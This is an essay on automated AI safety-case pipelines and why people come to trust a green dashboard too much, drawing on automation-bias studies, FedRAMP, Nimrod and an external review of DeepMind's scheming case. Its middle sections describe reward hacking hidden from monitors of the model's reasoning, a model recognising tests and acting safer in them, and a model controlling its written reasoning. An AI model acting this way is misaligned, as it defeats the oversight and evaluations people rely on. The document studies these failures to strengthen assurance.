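Even FedRAMP's indicators cover more than system settings. Eleven of the 46 have names that begin with "Reviewing", including one on whether executives support the company's security goals. Software can confirm that a review meeting took place, but a person still has to judge whether the executives' support is real.

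### An agreed catalogue

FedRAMP could write its indicators quickly because the SP 800-53 control catalogue already existed. All of the 46 indicators except the one on executive support list related controls from it. The links still need work. In October 2026, less than four months after publishing the rules, FedRAMP added 18 controls to the indicator on giving users only the access they need. But companies, assessors and agencies at least had the same catalogue to refer to when they disagreed.

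AI safety has no equivalent list of claims that together would make a model acceptably safe. The medication assistant's operator had to define a dangerous answer itself and work out that the case needed C3. If it had left C3 out, no standard checklist would have revealed the gap. Two companies could use the same data format, run their tests daily and hire the same assessor, and still make claims that nobody can compare.

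AI developers could begin with a catalogue of controls that resemble those in cybersecurity, such as recording the model version, isolating test environments and routing every answer through a filter. A longer catalogue would be harder to justify because nobody has shown which test results reliably predict serious harm.

### Passing the checks and failing at security

A good catalogue doesn't guarantee security either. The US retailer Target was certified as meeting the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, according to its chief executive at the time. Within three months, attackers had stolen about 40 million card numbers. Target's security software raised alerts during the attack, but staff decided the alerts didn't need immediate follow-up. More frequent compliance checks could have confirmed that the software was running and still not changed that decision.

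FedRAMP had a less serious failure in 2025, a breakdown in communication rather than a known breach. After the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an emergency directive about attacks on Cisco firewalls, FedRAMP wrote to cloud providers about it. FedRAMP (2026) reports that its messages "systematically failed to reach" providers because of poorly maintained inboxes and ticketing systems. A provider could have had every login setting right and still missed an urgent warning.

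FedRAMP responded by requiring providers to receive and deal with its messages as a condition of certification. It also sends them test messages every quarter, which show whether someone reads and responds to them. A check of settings could confirm only that each provider had an inbox.

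## How people come to trust a passing pipeline too much

Target's staff received alerts and had to decide what to do about them, but a passing pipeline doesn't prompt anyone to make a decision. If the medication assistant's dashboard has been green for 200 days, the safety lead has learned that checking the evidence behind it is usually a waste of time, and may approve the next release without checking.

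Automation complacency occurs when people check an automated system less because it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem that the software didn't flag, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice. The safety lead makes an error of omission by not noticing that the case lacks a claim, since a missing claim can't turn red. Approving a release because C2 is green, despite having read the supplier's email about a new model, is an error of commission.

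### Experiments with automated aids

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on both problems. In the best-known study of complacency, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system detected and fixed engine faults. The system missed some faults, which the volunteers were supposed to catch. They caught 82% of these when the system's reliability alternated between high and low, and 33% when it stayed constant. In a second experiment, volunteers whose only task was to watch the engine caught missed faults efficiently in both conditions.

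Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied automation bias in a similar simulation. All the volunteers had gauges that were always correct, and some also had a computer aid that was usually correct. Volunteers with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, its users followed the recommendation 65% of the time.

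Professional pilots made the same kinds of mistake. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots received a false engine fire warning while the other instruments showed a normal engine. All of them shut the engine down, and about two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and bias affect both novices and experts, that practice doesn't cure complacency, and that training or instructions don't prevent bias.

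The review linked complacency to doing several tasks at once, as most safety leads do. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, notes that researchers have also found automation bias in people with a single task, perhaps because the automated output was hard to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. For the medication assistant, approving E1 takes one click, while rereading its 600 answers would take about ten hours.

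### Physicians checking AI answers

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested what happens when a wrong answer comes with citations. They gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites its sources. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

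The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The most worrying cases were the 48 in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it.

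The numbers are small. The researchers also didn't assign supporting citations at random, so sources may have seemed supportive mostly on harder questions, where physicians were less sure of themselves. But the result is relevant to safety cases, because a link from a claim to its evidence looks a lot like a citation and may discourage questions in the same way.

A randomised trial gives better evidence of cause. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes how 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received suggestions without errors. The researchers inserted serious errors into some of the other group's suggestions, and that group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so the course was not enough to protect them, but the trial can't show whether it helped because there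 was no untrained group.

People don't always over-rely on automation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. In both samples, people switched from their own answer to incorrect AI advice less than 10% of the time. But the experiment measured only errors of commission, and a green dashboard may be more likely to cause errors of omission.

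None of the people in these studies was approving a release from a safety dashboard, so applying the results to assurance pipelines is an inference. The inference is most plausible for complacency, since a pipeline that passes nearly every day resembles the automation with constant reliability. But the pilots had to react quickly, while a safety lead may have days to decide and can ask a colleague. The AI models in the two medical studies are also old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but this could lead people to check them less.

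### How a dashboard can be green while a claim is false

A dashboard can turn green because jobs are missing or retries go unreported, but it can also turn green when the pipeline runs every test once and records every result correctly.

**The measure can miss the hazard.** Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example involving reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that works only on the test inputs. In one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related language in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

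A dashboard that counted hacking-related words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was not part of any production model. The medication assistant's operator could make a similar mistake by counting how often the assistant reports that it couldn't find a leaflet. If an editor then told the assistant to sound more confident, the count might fall because the assistant had started guessing doses.

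**Developers can tune to the tests.** Suppose the model gives dangerous answers 1% of the time, twice the limit in C1, and the first run of 600 questions finds six of them. Engineers add an instruction to the prompt for each one, as they are supposed to, and the next run finds none. If each instruction helps only with the question that inspired it, the rate on real questions is still about 1%. But the formula for E1 now gives an upper bound of 0.5%, which is valid only if nobody chose the new prompt for its performance on these questions.

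**The model may behave differently when it recognises a test.** OpenAI's study of simulated deployment showed that a model can tell most conventional tests from real use. This doesn't mean that a model acts on the difference, but a small calculation shows what could happen if it did. Suppose the medication assistant's model takes 98.9% of test questions and 5% of real ones for tests, about the rates in that study. Suppose also that it gives dangerous answers to 0.05% of the questions it takes for tests and to 1% of the others. The test would then measure

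0.989 × 0.05% + 0.011 × 1% = 0.06%,

while the rate in production would be

0.05 × 0.05% + 0.95 × 1% = 0.95%.

The model would then have about a 70% chance of giving 600 safe answers in the test, even though its rate of unsafe answers in production was almost twice the limit. Repeating the test would reproduce the misleading result.

Engineers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model that controls what it writes there may leave them out. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, and people didn't know this when the model came out because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

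**An overall figure can hide a weak part.** In Chanda's study, physicians kept their own right answer against wrong advice in 64.6% of cases overall, but they rarely did so when a citation seemed to support the advice. Similarly, suppose a tenth of the medication assistant's questions concern children, and 3% of the answers to those questions are dangerous, compared with 0.1% of its other answers. The overall rate is then 0.39%, so C1 is true and its node is green despite the much higher rate for children.

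### The Nimrod safety case

People can also trust a safety case too much when no software is involved. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The aircraft's recent safety case was supposed to find such hazards, but it classed the risk of fire in that part of the aircraft as tolerable.

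Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Their reasoning resembles that of a safety lead who trusts a pipeline after 200 green days, though they relied on the aircraft's record instead of a dashboard.

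BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote most of the safety case. It presented the work as finished with about 40% of the hazards still open and about 30% unclassified, and it did not give its customer those figures. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading the reports properly.

Automation would have helped with part of this. The customer could have run a simple query to list every open hazard without asking BAE Systems. But the hazard that probably killed the crew had a classification, though a wrong one, so a structural check would have passed it.

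### What an external review found

To find a wrong classification, someone has to question the reasoning. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* shows what this involved for Google DeepMind's case about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case relied on tests described in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*. Stealth is a model's ability to reason about and get around oversight, and situational awareness is its ability to work out and use facts about its own deployment. Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model needs both abilities to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacked at least one of them.

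Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in total. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests. Most of their concerns were about matters that the tests took for granted:

- **Purpose.** The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini or had written it only as research.
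- **Definitions.** The case did not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from one incident.
- **Scope.** The case covered "internal deployment", but didn't explain whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the case covered a person misusing a model that was scheming.
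- **Duration.** The case may not hold for long. Situational awareness can make a product more useful, so developers may be working to increase an ability whose absence the case relies on.

The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of over $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither accident involved deception. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' limit of $1 billion, but the CrowdStrike accident shows that one ordinary change can cause severe harm.

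DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" as support for a related premise, that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found no formal threat model or worked example behind the premise, only an analogy with the oversight of human employees.

A pipeline could rerun the stealth tests every night and get the same passing result without raising any of these concerns. If the premise about stealth is false, the tests can be accurate and still fail to support the conclusion. For the medication assistant, a reviewer might ask whether users understand its answers. C0 covers only dangerous answers, so the case doesn't address a parent who misreads a correct one.

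A full review of this kind for every monthly release would keep four people busy full-time. An operator could instead commission a review when the argument or its scope changes, and use automated tests in between.

### The case for automation

Manual review fails too, and the Nimrod case is an extreme example. An operator that goes back to checking by hand because it distrusts its pipeline would bring back other mistakes. In Chanda's study, withholding CORA's answers would have prevented the 23 harmful changes but left the 110 original errors uncorrected.

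Automation should also free people for work that needs judgement. Suppose the safety lead has 20 hours a month for one release and spends 14 collecting results, which leaves six for thinking about the argument. If the pipeline cuts collection to two hours, 18 remain.

This benefit depends on what the operator does with the time. If it starts releasing weekly and still allows 20 hours a month, each release gets five hours. Collecting results takes two of those hours, which leaves three for thinking, half as many as before.

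The remaining work can also be harder to do well. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites Bainbridge's observation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating routine work leaves people to watch for the unexpected while weakening the skills they need for it. A safety lead who no longer reads any test answers may get worse at recognizing a suspicious one. Reading a random 20 of the 600 each month would take about 20 minutes.

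### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Named owners.** In another flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some volunteers that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias. This supports naming a person who must explain why each top claim holds, as long as that person isn't judged mainly on release speed. A second approver may add less than expected, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

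*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to make their own decision first. Explanations could increase over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. Before looking at the dashboard, the safety lead could therefore write down which claims a change should reopen. If the list includes C2 but the dashboard shows C2 as green, someone has to explain the difference. This check takes a few minutes and would have exposed the missing dependency in E2's record.

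**Planted faults.** Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had engineering students use an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system. Students who had seen the aid fail in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they still made some mistakes. An operator could similarly plant a false green verdict occasionally, for example by linking E2 to C1 in a copy of the case, and record whether the safety lead notices. Someone else has to know about each planted fault and make sure it can't lead to a real release.

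Planting a fault each month would also give a rough measure of the reviewer's performance. But if the safety lead found nine of 12 in a year, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 47%. The measure would also exclude hazards that nobody has thought of, because nobody can plant them.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' scores on a public set of mathematics questions with their scores on newly written questions of similar difficulty. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new questions, while many leading models showed little difference. Hidden questions can therefore expose overfitting. Gray Swan publishes safety test results for AI models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data.

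Keeping test questions private isn't enough to stop developers from tuning the model to them if the developers learn which ones it failed. The medication assistant's operator could draw 600 questions at random from a hidden bank for each release and retire any that it shows to the engineers. It would still need some fixed questions to compare versions accurately. Hiding the questions also doesn't prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested, because it can recognise the style of a test it has never seen.

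**Independent review.** The DeepMind review is good evidence that outsiders can find important gaps, but it is only one review and doesn't show whether the findings changed a decision. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which may have had answers to some of their questions. The Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, which shows that independence is of little use if the reviewer doesn't read the case. An operator could ask for the reviewer's list of doubts, because a review that found none should be checked again.

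The TAIP experiments show that software can quickly report an explicit "inconclusive" state when required evidence is missing, but they don't show that people make better decisions as a result. People may come to ignore the label if it is often a false alarm, so any benefit depends on accurate change impact analysis.

**Checks of understanding.** Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, develop Bloomfield's concern about safety cases that nobody at the operator can explain, and blame both pressure to move quickly and AI-written documents. They propose that the person making the decision also write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small assurance case for the claim that their own understanding is good enough. It covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and how the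 organisation has framed that decision. For each subject, the person has to show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. The person also lists what they don't understand and whether it matters.

For the medication assistant's safety argument, the tests might be:

| Ability | Question for the safety lead |
|---|---|
| Explain | Why does C0 need C3? |
| Reason | If the filter catches only 80% of dangerous answers, what limit can C0 support? |
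| Predict | Which claims will reopen when the supplier changes the model? |
| Challenge | What is the best reason to doubt E1? |
| Revise | How should the case change if the assistant can read photographs? |

The answer to the second question is one dangerous answer in 1,000, twice the original limit. A safety lead who had looked only at the colours would also struggle to answer most of the other questions.

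Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They found that explaining why the understanding was sufficient led them to change the system, the safety argument and the decision. They also devised tests for all five abilities, but nobody has taken them yet, so it isn't known whether the tests can distinguish a decision-maker who understands the case from one who has memorised it.
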